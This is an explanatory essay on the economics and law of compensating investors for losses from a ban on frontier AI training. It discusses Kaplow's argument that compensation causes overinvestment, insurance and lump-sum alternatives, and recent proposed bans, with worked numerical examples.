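# The economics of compensating losses from a ban on frontier AI

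## What a frontier AI ban would cost investors, and the ways to soften the loss

When a government changes the law, people who invested under the old rules can lose money, and economists and lawyers have argued since the 1960s about whether the state should compensate them. A ban on frontier AI would raise the same question. Some politicians and researchers want to stop the development of the most capable AI systems because they fear such systems could escape human control, but companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars expecting development to continue.

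A frontier AI ban is a law that prohibits training or developing the most capable general AI systems but allows other AI. This permitted AI would include narrow tools, such as programs that read X-rays, and existing models below the law's limits.

### Legal transitions and transition relief

A legal transition is a change in the law that alters the value of investments made before it. A resulting fall in an investment's value is a transition loss, and a rise is a transition gain. In the survey *Transition Policy*, Kaplow (2003), an economist at Harvard Law School, defines the problem broadly as arising whenever someone makes a decision whose results depend on uncertain future government policy. A change that everyone could foresee with certainty causes no transition loss, because investors allowed for it from the start.

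A law can cause such losses without being retroactive. Kaplow gives the example of an investment that pays out evenly over thirty years. If a tax rule changes after the first year and applies only to later years, lawyers will call the change prospective, yet it affects twenty-nine thirtieths of the return. A data centre that opened in 2025 to train frontier models would be in the same position under a ban that took effect in 2027 and did not penalise earlier training.

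Gains are as common as losses, though the people who gain seldom draw attention to it. A specialised medical software firm that expected to lose its customers to a general model would be worth more on the day a ban passed. Kaplow argues that gains and losses should be analysed in the same way, so when he writes of "compensation" for losses, he normally means taxing gains as well.

In this literature, ex ante means before the investment, when the law's future is still uncertain, and ex post means after the law has changed. Viewed ex post, compensating an investor for a loss only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. But investors weigh the prospect of that payment, among other things, when they decide how much to build, and most of the economic dispute is about how it affects that ex ante decision.

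Transition relief is any measure that softens transition losses. To see the main forms side by side, take a law that forbids training runs above 10^24 operations, and a company that opened a data centre for such runs a year earlier. (An operation is a single arithmetic step. The number of them that go into training a model is the usual measure of the model's scale.)

| Form of relief | What the government does | What happens to the company |
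|---|---|---|
| Compensation | Pays those who bear a transition loss | It stops at once and receives the fall in the data centre's value |
| Grandfathering | Exempts investments made before the change | It may keep training above the limit in that building, and nobody may do so in a newer one |
| Delay | Starts the rule some time after passing it | It has two more years of unrestricted training |
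| Partial application | Applies only part of the rule, or applies it less strictly to older investments | Its limit is 10^25 operations, while new data centres get 10^24 |
| Phase-in | Applies the rule in steps that grow stricter | Its limit falls from 10^26 to 10^25 to 10^24 over three years |

Compensation costs the treasury money and lets the ban apply in full from the first day. The other four ways to soften the loss cost the treasury nothing upfront, because they let the company recover its money by continuing for a while the training that the law is meant to stop. That concession may do little harm in a tax reform, but it may be very dangerous when the reason for the law is a risk of catastrophe.

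The wording of a rule can also soften investors' losses without a separate relief clause. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the U.S. Senate bill *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), which would halt building until Congress passes safety legislation. A rule aimed at new construction exempts existing data centres, and their owners would probably profit from it because nobody could build competing ones.

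### Two proposals for a ban

How much investors lose depends on what exactly the law forbids, and the two most concrete proposals differ a good deal on that.

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Its permanent part forbids anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence. Their short summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines this as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity also counts.

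The bill's temporary part is a pause on advanced AI. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the pause would cover systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. The bill sets no calendar date for this, so investors can't know how long the pause would last. Afterwards, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. People who break the law could face up to twenty years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. Shareholders' losses from that penalty would be a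 punishment for breaking the law, separate from the losses the law causes to companies that obey it.

The bill is severe on existing systems. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes a provision under which no person may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "precursor" characteristics, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Since the sponsors' press release described current models as able to automate research, Reason concludes that the bill would outlaw what the leading laboratories run now. Reason is a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, but the wording supports its reading, because "possess" and "deploy" leave little room for a model that was finished before the law passed. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but it could still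 stop the most valuable ones. The summary also says the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let a company alter an existing model and keep it, if anyone can remove such capabilities reliably.

The summary includes no compensation, no exemption for older systems and no delay. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, which Sen. Bernie Sanders' office released on 3 September, twenty days before the bill, includes none of these either. In the terms of the table above, the sponsors propose complete and immediate application with no relief.

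The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress when the Associated Press reported on it in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). In November Casar spoke of a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs and builds better AI. Neither bill needs to pass to affect investors. As Kaplow points out, an investment's value may change whenever the probability of a reform does, and it may rise when a government drops a reform that once had a real chance.

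The second proposal, which is older and more detailed, is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that argues for a halt to superintelligence research, published it in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, because these would let developers get around the limit on scale. The halt could last for decades.

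The ceiling is a tenth of the threshold for the Sanders and Casar pause, and it would cover models well behind the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Nobody could lawfully use that much compute to train an equivalent model, but people could keep using R1 because the treaty preserves access to existing AI.

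Chips get similar treatment. Any cluster larger than the equivalent of sixteen H100s (the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick) would have to operate in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect many small firms as well as large ones. Owners would have 120 days to declare clusters above this size. The chips would stay in private hands, and the draft mentions compensation for the cost of centralizing them, but it does not promise to cover AI investors' other losses. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, and they sketch a version that phases in the full restrictions.

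### What investors own, and what would keep its value

Chips are the largest single item and among the easier ones to redeploy. They are used both to train new AI models and to run finished ones, which is called inference. A ban on frontier training would end part of the first use, but inference would remain legal under the Scher draft. Chips could still lose value, because those released from training would compete for inference work and push rental prices down, and customers would never get the better models for which they might have paid more. Export controls, which are part of both proposals, would shrink the resale market abroad. Chips also age quickly, so a pause of a few years could cost the owner of an idle chip nearly as much as a permanent ban.

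A data centre's building, cooling and especially its connection to the electricity grid would keep much of their value after a ban, because they could be used for permitted AI or for non-AI work such as ordinary cloud computing. A remote campus designed for enormous training runs would keep less of its value.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it behaves. Whether a ban gives their owner a transition loss or a transition gain depends almost entirely on how it is drafted. If the Sanders and Casar bill makes it a crime to possess a model with a precursor characteristic, that model's weights are worth nothing to a law-abiding owner, unless the department can supervise a repair. Under the Scher draft, the same weights might become more valuable. A leading model normally loses its edge within months, when a rival trains a better one. A ban on training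 better models would prevent that, and no newcomer could lawfully match the leading model by the same means.

Know-how is harder to save. Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, attributes AI progress mainly to better data curation, heavy spending on computing, management techniques and technical skill, and much less to discrete inventions that a company could patent. Some of this expertise carries over to narrow tools, but knowing how to keep a vast training run from failing has few other uses, and the treaty's limits on research would rule out some of those. The engineers who have this knowledge also invested in acquiring it, like the medical student in one of Kaplow's examples, whose return on years of training depends on later health policy.

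Supply contracts spread the loss beyond the AI companies. Developers and cloud firms have signed long-term contracts to buy chips and electricity and to lease buildings. If the contracts still bind after a ban, these firms pay for things they can no longer use as planned. If the ban excuses them from paying, the loss passes to the chipmakers, power companies and landlords, and then to their lenders.

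Shares are a claim on all the assets above, so adding the fall in share prices to the fall in the value of chips, weights and contracts would count the same loss twice. Employees who hold equity have the same kind of claim but are more exposed. An engineer at an AI company may depend on it for both salary and savings, while a pension fund with a small stake in the company has many other investments.

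### Money spent, share value and loss

For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together that is as much as $740 billion. Bloomberg counted more than $3 trillion in future commitments by those four and Oracle, including leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI, The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, went public on 19 November, and the first day's closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

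The loss caused by a ban is the difference between what an asset would be worth without the ban and what it would be worth under it. None of the figures above measures that difference. An asset may now be worth more or less than the money spent on it, and share value reflects expected future profits, with some allowance already made for the chance of a ban.

Suppose a data centre cost $10 billion to build. If a ban were impossible it would be worth $12 billion, and under a ban, with permitted AI as its only AI business, it would be worth $7 billion. Investors put the chance of a ban at one in five. Leaving aside any extra discount for risk, the market value before the vote is then

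0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 7 = $11 billion.

When the ban passes, the asset's value drops from $11 billion to $7 billion. The owner, who had spent $10 billion, loses $4 billion that day. The ban's full effect is $5 billion, because fear of it had already taken $1 billion off the price. In general, let V be the value without any prospect of a ban, B the value under the ban, and p the probability that investors assign to a ban before it passes. The ban costs the owner V − B in total, of which (1 − p)(V − B) is lost on the day it passes. The more likely investors think a ban is, the smaller the drop that day, although the total loss is the same.

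Another reason share prices are a noisy guide is that they can swing widely without a ban. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the flotation, but by 4 December, Fortune reported, they stood about 45% above it. Those prices imply that the company's value rose from under $1.5 trillion to nearly $2.2 trillion in about two weeks.

### The legal question and the economic one

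A government might sometimes be legally required to compensate investors. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation, and in 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. Musser notes that trade secrecy is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their intellectual property, including model weights. xAI has already made a takings argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level information about their training data. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law with a preliminary injunction, because xAI had not shown that the disclosures threatened any trade secret. The company's appeal was pending in June. The ruling settles little about a ban, which would forbid companies to use their trade secrets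 but would not make them disclose them. Courts would probably ask whether the ban had ended all economic use of the property. If it had not, they would probably consider how much it had reduced the property's value and upset investors' reasonable expectations. Governments also have defences, including a doctrine that lets them take property in an emergency without paying.

The economic question is which rule about payment would have the best effects on what people build before a ban, who carries the risk and how governments behave. A legislature has to answer it even where the courts leave it free to pay nothing. Three theories dominate the discussion. Louis Kaplow argues that compensation causes overinvestment, because investors who expect the state to cover their losses will build too much of whatever it may later have to ban. Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld treat compensation as insurance,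 worth having when people who dislike risk cannot buy private cover against a change in the law. Frank Michelman would have the government pay when the distress and lost future production caused by an uncompensated loss exceed the cost of valuing and settling claims.

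## Kaplow's argument that compensation causes overinvestment

Tax lawyers used to argue that when a government repeals a tax break, people who had already invested because of it deserve some relief. Michael Graetz attacked that view in 1977, and Kaplow extended the attack to every kind of legal change, including court rulings and the seizure of land, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986). He argued that if the new law is a good one, the state should usually leave investors to bear their transition losses. Adler, in *Legal Transitions*, credits the article with overturning the conventional wisdom. Kaplow later wrote that readers had often ignored its qualifications, and he partly blamed his own "excessive exuberance or carelessness".

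### Why a ban is like a flood

Kaplow's argument starts from the premise that, to an investor, a loss caused by government is like one caused by nature or the market. A company that builds a warehouse on a flood plain may lose it to a flood. A company that builds a data centre may lose most of the building's value to a ban, but it might lose just as much if a rival found a way to train equally good models on a hundredth of the chips. In *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (1989), the formal version of the argument, Kaplow claims that for virtually any policy change one can name a market event that would have the same effect on investors. Few people think taxpayers owe anything to a company whose product has become obsolete, and Kaplow sees no reason, as far as incentives go, to treat a company differently because its loss came from a legislature.

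The owner's loss is normally a loss to society as well. If the law forbids frontier training, equipment with no other use becomes worthless, and the chips and labour that went into it are wasted. Someone should weigh that risk before building starts, and an owner who will bear the whole loss has every reason to, because building becomes less profitable as a ban becomes more likely. An owner who expects the state to cover half the loss has reason to weigh only the other half, and one who expects full compensation can plan as if the ban will never come. Governments that regularly pay for flood damage encourage building on flood plains in the same way. Kaplow wrote in *General Characteristics of Rules* (1997) that transition relief creates an externality, a cost that falls on someone other than the person whose decision causes it, even though economists often defend government action as a way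 to correct externalities.

Compensation would also protect people from risk, and many would pay to avoid a gamble even at fair odds. Kaplow answers that they can buy insurance or spread their savings over many companies, and that both distort incentives less than government compensation. He thinks this point is especially important for large corporations, because most of their shareholders hold diversified portfolios and can treat a loss at one company much as a risk-neutral investor would.

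Kaplow's argument assumes that investors know in advance how likely a ban is and whether the state will pay, which is open to doubt for AI. It also assumes that the new law is worth having.

### How much relief adds to the incentive to build

Let k be the amount a developer invests. As before, p is the probability of a ban, V is what the investment is worth without one and B is what it is worth under one, but V and B now depend on k. Write V′ and B′ for the value that the last dollar adds in each case. Society does best when the expected return on the last dollar just covers that dollar:

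(1 − p)V′ + pB′ = 1.

Anything beyond this level is overinvestment. Now suppose the state will pay a share g of the loss, V − B. The developer goes on building until

(1 − p)V′ + pB′ + pg(V′ − B′) = 1.

The new term is the compensation that the developer can expect on the last dollar it invests. It equals the chance of a ban (p), times the share of the loss that the state covers (g), times the amount by which that dollar increases the loss. The developer adds this term to the true marginal return. If a bigger data centre means a bigger loss, the term is positive, and the developer keeps building after the true return on a dollar has fallen below a dollar. Kaplow proves that the waste grows with g and that the best value of g is zero.

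The same equation covers transition gains. For a company that would profit from a ban, such as a maker of narrow medical software, V − B is negative, and g becomes the share of the windfall that the state taxes away. The company then invests too little before the ban in the permitted AI that customers would need afterward.

### A worked example

Take a developer that spends k billion dollars on a data centre for frontier training. Without a ban it earns 3k − k²/20 billion, so that each extra billion adds less than the one before. With a ban, which has a probability of 0.4, it can only resell the hardware for 0.25k. The expected surplus, meaning the expected value of the project minus its cost, is

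0.6(3k − k²/20) + 0.4(0.25k) − k = 0.9k − 0.03k².

The surplus is greatest at k = 15. A developer that expects no relief keeps the whole surplus, so it builds $15 billion worth. If the state pays a share g of the loss, the developer's expected profit rises by 0.4g(2.75k − k²/20), and it builds more.

| Share of the loss the state pays | Investment ($ billion) | Payment if a ban passes ($ billion) | Expected surplus ($ billion) |
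|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0 | 6.75 |
| Half | 18.1 | 16.7 | 6.46 |
| All | 20 | 35 | 6.00 |

The payment does not count towards the surplus, because taxpayers lose what the developer receives. At $20 billion, the last dollar invested has an expected return of only 70 cents. The developer spends it anyway, because it also expects 30 cents of compensation. It would invest the same amount if a ban were impossible.

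A legislature might try to limit the damage by refunding only what the developer spent, not its lost profits. In this example, that would cut the bill after a ban from $35 billion to $15 billion, but the developer would still build $20 billion worth. It would break even under a ban however much it built, so it would consider only its profit if no ban came.

In this example, full compensation wastes $750 million, a ninth of the surplus, while the expected payment is $14 billion. The first half of the compensation also does less harm than the second, because the surplus changes slowly near its peak. A supporter of modest compensation could reasonably argue that the waste is tolerable. The actual waste would depend on how strongly investment responds to expected returns, which the example assumes. If shortages of chips or electricity already limit construction, the promise of compensation would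 probably do more to raise chip prices than to increase the number of data centres.

### Why poor insurance does not rescue compensation

Kaplow's main technical achievement in the 1989 paper is to show that the lack of good insurance against a change in the law is not enough to justify relief. Someone could accept the argument so far and still want the state to pay for that reason.

Kaplow first supposes that an insurer can see how much the developer builds, and so can charge a premium that rises with the size of the data centre. If the developer builds $15 billion worth, it would lose $30 billion of value in a ban, so a fair premium for full cover is 0.4 × 30 = $12 billion. The developer pays it and ends up with $6.75 billion whether or not a ban passes. If it builds $20 billion worth, the premium rises to $14 billion and it ends up with $6 billion. The insured developer therefore still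 chooses to build $15 billion worth, and it bears no risk. Compensation from the state would also remove the risk, but without the premium that stops the developer from building more.

If the insurer cannot observe the investment, private insurance has the same defect as compensation, which economists call moral hazard. People have less incentive to avoid a loss when someone else will bear part of it. The insurer and developer therefore compromise on partial cover, say half the loss. They stop at the point where the protection from a little more cover is no longer worth the overbuilding it would cause and the resulting rise in the premium.

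Suppose the state tries to help by paying half the loss in place of the private policy. The developer still faces the other half, so it buys some private insurance on top. That extra insurance encourages it to build more, and the state bears half of any additional loss. The insurer has no reason to charge for the state's half, so the premium is lower than the full cost of the extra cover. Under fairly ordinary assumptions about risk aversion, the developer ends up with more total cover than it would have bought without the state payment, and it builds more.

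In Kaplow's proof, a private insurer could have offered any cover the state can offer, at a fair premium. The developer could have bought that policy and did not, because the extra protection was not worth its full cost. Funding the same cover through taxes does not make it worth that cost. In Kaplow's model, the people who receive relief also pay the taxes that fund it, so they are worse off. With an AI ban, taxpayers who own little or no stock in the companies would bear most of the cost, and shareholders might gain overall.

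The proof assumes that moral hazard is the only flaw in insurance markets, so it does not apply where insurers offer no cover at any price. Masur and Nash, writing in the *New York University Law Review*, conclude that private markets will not be able to provide adequate insurance against legal transitions. Kaplow concedes that a company may know better than any insurer how likely the government is to ban its product, partly because the company's own research affects the odds. An AI laboratory that has tested its unreleased models is an obvious example. Insurers who suspect that their customers know more about the risk than they do will raise their prices or decline to offer cover.

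A tax can sometimes replace the missing premium. Miceli argues in *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* that compensation does not change how much landowners invest once they take account of the property taxes that fund it. An owner who builds more can expect a larger payment if the state takes the land, but pays more tax in the meantime, and the two effects cancel out. For AI, this would require something like a levy on frontier data centres that rose with their value. If general taxation funded the compensation, a developer's tax bill would hardly reflect the extra compensation it could claim by building more, and Kaplow's argument would still apply.

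### Harm to other people and charges for the past

The argument so far includes only the money that a data centre can lose for its owners and for the taxpayers who cover their losses. A government that bans frontier training presumably believes that the training also endangers other people.

Suppose each dollar invested does an average of 30 cents of harm to others. The surplus net of that harm is 0.6k − 0.03k². Net surplus is now highest, at $3 billion, when the developer invests $10 billion. A developer that expects no relief still invests $15 billion, because it doesn't bear the harm, and the net surplus falls to $2.25 billion. With full compensation it invests $20 billion and the net surplus is zero, yet the developer expects a profit of $20 billion, $14 billion of it from compensation.

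Refusing relief is therefore not enough. If a product was dangerous all along and the government had failed to notice, Kaplow would have the government both leave its makers with their losses and charge them for the harm they did before the ban. Makers who expected this charge would take the full harm into account from the start.

Suppose that frontier training turns out to be harmful in exactly the 40% of cases in which the government bans it, and that it then does 75 cents of harm per dollar invested. The average harm is still 30 cents per dollar. If the government bills the developer for the harm when it imposes the ban, the developer expects to pay 30 cents on each dollar it invests, so it builds $10 billion worth. It only needs to know the odds beforehand, not whether its product is dangerous, and the prospect of a bill gives it a reason to investigate further and make the product safer.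 Kaplow adds that companies sometimes know more about such dangers than the government does. This is surely true of AI laboratories, which can test a model before anyone outside has seen it.

One weakness of the scheme is that the developer may be unable to pay. The developer in the example would owe $7.5 billion after a ban and could raise $2.5 billion by selling its hardware. If it has no other assets, its owners lose only their stake. Knowing this, they would invest about $13.3 billion, which is closer to what they would invest without any charge than to the best amount. The damage from the catastrophes that supporters of a ban have in mind would be many times what any company could pay.

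Adler doubts, on more philosophical grounds, that anyone can rank two outcomes of a retroactive rule by total welfare, even in principle. Some people pay fines that they would otherwise have avoided, and others escape injuries because the prospect of fines made companies more careful. Adding everything up in dollars, as in the example, assumes that such a ranking is possible.

### New information or changed circumstances

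Whether Kaplow would charge for the past depends on why the law changed. Such a charge gives investors the right incentives if the government has learned something new about conditions that already existed, but the wrong ones if the conditions themselves have changed. Suppose a pollutant does no damage until farmers introduce a new strain of crop that is sensitive to it. A ban now makes sense, but the factory's earlier emissions hurt nobody, and charging for them would discourage worthwhile investment.

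Legislators might also decide that they should have banned frontier training years ago. That alone would not justify taking back the profits made since. Kaplow imagines a new study showing that the government should have built a highway twenty years earlier, through land where buildings now stand. The buildings were useful throughout those twenty years because there was no highway, so taxing the rent they earned would be wasteful. If the highway is still a good idea, the government should clear the land now and pay the owners nothing for future rent.

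Frontier AI has features of both cases. Most advocates of a ban mainly fear systems that do not exist yet. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, which makes sense only if they regard those models as tolerable. On this view, a data centre spent its early years training useful and reasonably safe models, and circumstances changed later, when growing capabilities created the danger. Under Kaplow's reasoning, the owner would bear the loss but would not also be charged for the earlier years.

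The parallel with the crop is imperfect. The factory had nothing to do with the farmers' new seeds, whereas AI developers' own work brings the dangerous systems closer. Even if a training run in 2024 hurt nobody directly, the early investment in it might have done harm by shortening the time available to prepare for its successors.

Other harms fit the description of new information much better. If investigators found that a model released two years before a ban had been helping criminals empty people's bank accounts since its release, only the knowledge of the harm would be new. Kaplow's argument would support a charge for that harm, with or without a ban.

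The hardest case is a past risk that caused no harm. Researchers might discover that an earlier training run had carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. This too is new information, because nobody recognised the danger at the time, but there is no damage to charge for. To give developers the right incentive, the government would have to charge for the risk itself, at a probability that experts would dispute. If the catastrophe had happened, there might be no government left to charge them. Kaplow's argument therefore supports leaving developers with their losses much more firmly than it supports charging them for past conduct, at least where the reason for the ban is a disaster that has not occurred.

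### Payments that do not depend on the investment

Kaplow credits *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) with the first formal proof that compensation causes overinvestment. The paper studies land that the state takes for public projects, and its result is more precise than the claim that compensation is inefficient. Blume and Rubinfeld also argued for compensation as insurance in an article published the same year, and Kaplow complains that neither article tries to reconcile the two arguments.

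Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, give a simple derivation. An owner spends x on improving a piece of land, which makes it worth V(x). With probability p the state takes the land and the improvements are lost, and the owner receives compensation of C(x). Society wants the owner to invest until (1 − p)V′ = 1. The owner actually invests until

(1 − p)V′ + pC′ = 1,

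where C′ is the extra compensation that the last dollar of investment brings. The two conditions match only if C′ is zero. In other words, compensation has to be a lump-sum payment, one whose size does not depend on how much the recipient invested. Nothing in the mathematics says how big it should be. Zero is a lump sum, and so is a billion dollars.

In the data centre example, suppose the state promises the developer $10 billion if a ban passes, whatever it has built by then. This adds $4 billion to its expected profit at every level of investment, so it still builds 15. Kaplow accepts this point in a footnote to the 1989 paper, but says that real compensation rarely works this way. For a highway, it would mean paying every owner along the route the same amount, whether the plot held a shed or a hotel. A flat payment to every frontier AI developer would also encourage people to set up as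 frontier developers.

The proof also requires the state's decision to be independent of what owners do with their land. Blume and colleagues found that when it is not, neither zero nor full compensation is generally efficient. A careful government will hesitate to demolish a valuable building, so an owner who expects no compensation can protect the land by building more on it. Likewise, a ban would destroy $30 billion of value if the developer has built 15 and $35 billion if it has built 20. A government that weighs this loss against the danger is a little less likely to pass the ban in the second case. Shavell (2008) similarly points out that what people have already done to comply with the old rules can reduce the net benefit of changing them.

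Kaplow doubts that this matters much. An investor who overbuilds loses even more if the government regulates anyway, and regulation usually covers a whole class of activity, so no single investor can do much to sway the decision. The second point is weaker for frontier AI than for most industries, because a few companies are spending so much that any legislature considering a ban would notice.

Miceli and Segerson describe a payment that would remove both temptations. The state pays a fixed sum equal to the loss on an investment of the efficient size, however much the developer actually builds. In the example, this is $30 billion if the chance of a ban stays at 0.4. Extra building earns no extra compensation, and because the sum covers the full loss on a data centre of the efficient size, the developer gains nothing by trying to become too big to ban. But officials would have to know the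 efficient size, and even investors in the industry disagree widely about it.

In *Taking the Castle*, Shapiro (2002) still calls the logic of the 1984 paper sound but doubts its practical lesson. He points out that he and his co-authors assumed a passive government that takes land only when an outside event of known probability occurs, whereas real agencies have their own aims. He also thinks voters in a democracy would find zero compensation for seized property so unfair that no government could sustain it.

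### If the ban is a mistake

Kaplow's conclusion depends on the new law being desirable. Many people believe a frontier AI ban would not be, but they can still accept part of the argument.

Investing without regard to the risk of a ban is wasteful even if the ban is bad policy. A building demolished for a highway is worth nothing afterwards, even if the highway was a mistake, and a data centre that nobody may use for frontier training similarly loses much of its value whatever the ban's merits. In the first version of the example, with no harm to others, building 20 instead of 15 wastes $750 million even if the ban protects nobody, because there is a 40% chance that the extra capacity will be resold for a quarter of its cost. Someone who opposes the ban but thinks it may well pass should still want investors to allow for that possibility.

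An opponent who thinks frontier training is safe can, however, reject the part about harm. They will put the harm at zero, which makes $15 billion the best level and leaves nothing to charge for retroactively. Someone who thinks frontier AI has large benefits for people other than its developers and their customers can argue that the best level is higher still. If each dollar invested benefits others by an average of 30 cents, the best level is $20 billion, which is what full compensation would produce. Compensation would then correct underinvestment, but only by luck. A subsidy tied to the benefit would also correct it, without waiting for a ban.

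Kaplow has a blunt reply to anyone who defends relief on the ground that governments usually make bad laws: the natural remedy for a bad reform is to stop it, for instance by delaying it for ever. Compensation leaves the bad law in force and sends taxpayers the bill. Nor is it realistic to pay investors only when a law is a mistake, since a government able to recognise the mistake would probably not have passed the law. (Some opponents would demand compensation in the hope that the expense would deter the legislature, but that is a claim about how governments behave.)

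He also argues that his conclusion holds on average as long as governments are right more often than wrong. This is reasonable for a standing policy that covers thousands of tax changes and safety rules. It is less persuasive for a single ban of this size, where so much depends on whether one judgement about danger is correct. If that judgement is wrong, a policy of no relief will have discouraged valuable work for years before the ban as well as after it.

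### Did investors rely on the law?

Companies that had obeyed every rule would object that they relied on the law as it stood when they built their data centres, often at enormous cost, and that the government then changed it.

Kaplow calls this kind of argument circular. Investors can reasonably expect compensation for changes in the law only if governments normally provide it. The expectation comes from the policy, so a legislature cannot use it to decide which policy to choose. Nor can investors claim that they were entitled to an unchanging law, because everyone knows that legislatures exist to change it. In *When disadvantageous changes in tax rules are introduced*, Shaviro attributes an earlier version of the point to Graetz, who objected that people who treat a tax break as irrevocable are assuming what they need to prove.

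A San Francisco land dispute that Shapiro discusses illustrates the reply. A developer named Haas assembled a plot on Russian Hill and agreed to pay about $1.6 million for the final purchase once the city permitted an apartment tower. The city gave its initial approval, Haas paid, and construction began. After neighbours protested, the city limited building heights in the area. The land lost much of its value, and a court refused Haas compensation.

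Shapiro asks what Haas's land would have cost if the city had guaranteed never to impose new limits. If it would have cost $2 million, Haas had already received a $400,000 discount for taking the risk, and compensation would have paid him a second time. If he had instead counted on the city to cover any loss, then by the logic of the 1984 paper he had invested too much. The same question applies to anyone who bought shares in an AI company after a ban became a real possibility. The case against compensation is weaker for someone who invested when nobody was discussing a ban, because the price then would have included no discount.

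Hasen (2010), in *Legal Transitions and the Problem of Reliance*, defends the older view. One of his objections is that the recent literature treats a change in the law as just another change in the facts. The objection has some merit, because a legislature decides who will bear the cost of a law and can be asked to justify its decision, while a natural event such as a flood involves no such choice. But this difference bears mainly on what the state owes people, and it does not show that investors who expect compensation will build the right amount.

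Investors have a stronger claim to compensation when the government deliberately encouraged them to rely on a policy. Logue argues in *Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* (1996) that for certain kinds of tax change the efficient policy is full relief through guaranteed grandfathering. If a government offers ten years of tax credits to anyone who builds a data centre and then cancels them after three, investors will discount its next offer, and it will have to promise more to attract the same investment. Kaplow answers that a government can sign a contract if it wants to bind itself. When it chooses an ordinary subsidy instead, it keeps the freedom to change course, and investors can see this. Merely leaving frontier training lawful is a weaker commitment than a contract or a subsidy.

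## Whether investors foresee a ban and expect to be paid

A promise of compensation can change what a company builds only if the company thinks that a ban might pass and that the government would then pay. Kaplow's 1989 proof assumes that investors hold both beliefs, but AI investors may hold neither.

### Investors who think a ban is impossible

Kaplow considers the extreme case of people who wrongly put the chance of a reform at zero. They already invest too much because they ignore a real danger, but relief can't make them invest more because they never expect to collect it. They also buy no private insurance, since any premium looks too high for a loss they think will never come. Paying them afterwards would therefore spare them a heavy loss without distorting their earlier decisions. A standard argument for disaster relief uses the same reasoning.

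Kaplow still prefers compulsory insurance to compensation after a loss. People who must pay a premium before building on a flood plain will build less there, even if they still believe it will never flood.

The data centre from the overinvestment example earns, in billions of dollars, 3k − k²/20 without a ban and 0.25k with one, and the true chance of a ban is 0.4. Under compulsory insurance, the state covers the whole loss and charges the developer 0.4 times that loss in advance.

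| Chance the developer gives a ban | Builds with no relief ($ billion) | Builds with full compensation ($ billion) | Builds with compulsory insurance ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (correct) | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| 10% | 19.2 | 20 | 15 |
| Zero | 20 | 20 | 15 |

A developer that thinks a ban is impossible sees the premium as a tax. It expects a profit of 0.9k − 0.03k² after paying the premium. This equals the true expected surplus, so the developer builds the right amount even though it is wrong about the ban.

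If the developer puts the chance of a ban at 10%, full compensation adds only $0.8 billion to what it builds, compared with $5 billion if it knows the true odds. In the first case, most of the waste comes from misjudging the risk, and refusing compensation does little to prevent it. Kaplow's argument against compensation is therefore weakest when investors most underestimate the risk of a ban.

He adds that a government that knows more than investors about the odds should first try telling them, and that insurance makes sense only if they can't or won't take the information in. He also says that some investors will see the risk clearly and buy private cover on top of the state's, which would encourage them to overbuild. The state would then have to forbid the extra cover or charge those investors a higher premium.

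The premium would be hard to set for AI. Officials can estimate flood risk from decades of river records, but a premium on frontier data centres would require the government to publish an estimate of the chance that it will ban them. A government that considered frontier AI safe would charge almost nothing, even if its successor was likely to disagree. The premium would also come too late to affect data centres that companies have already built.

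### What share prices can reveal

AI investors have had plenty of warning of a possible ban. When Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill in September 2026, Roll Call covered it alongside calls for a pause from industry and government. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of several leading AI companies had endorsed the bill. A month later, Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that it could face "disproportionate regulatory action" over its stance on AI safety, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*.

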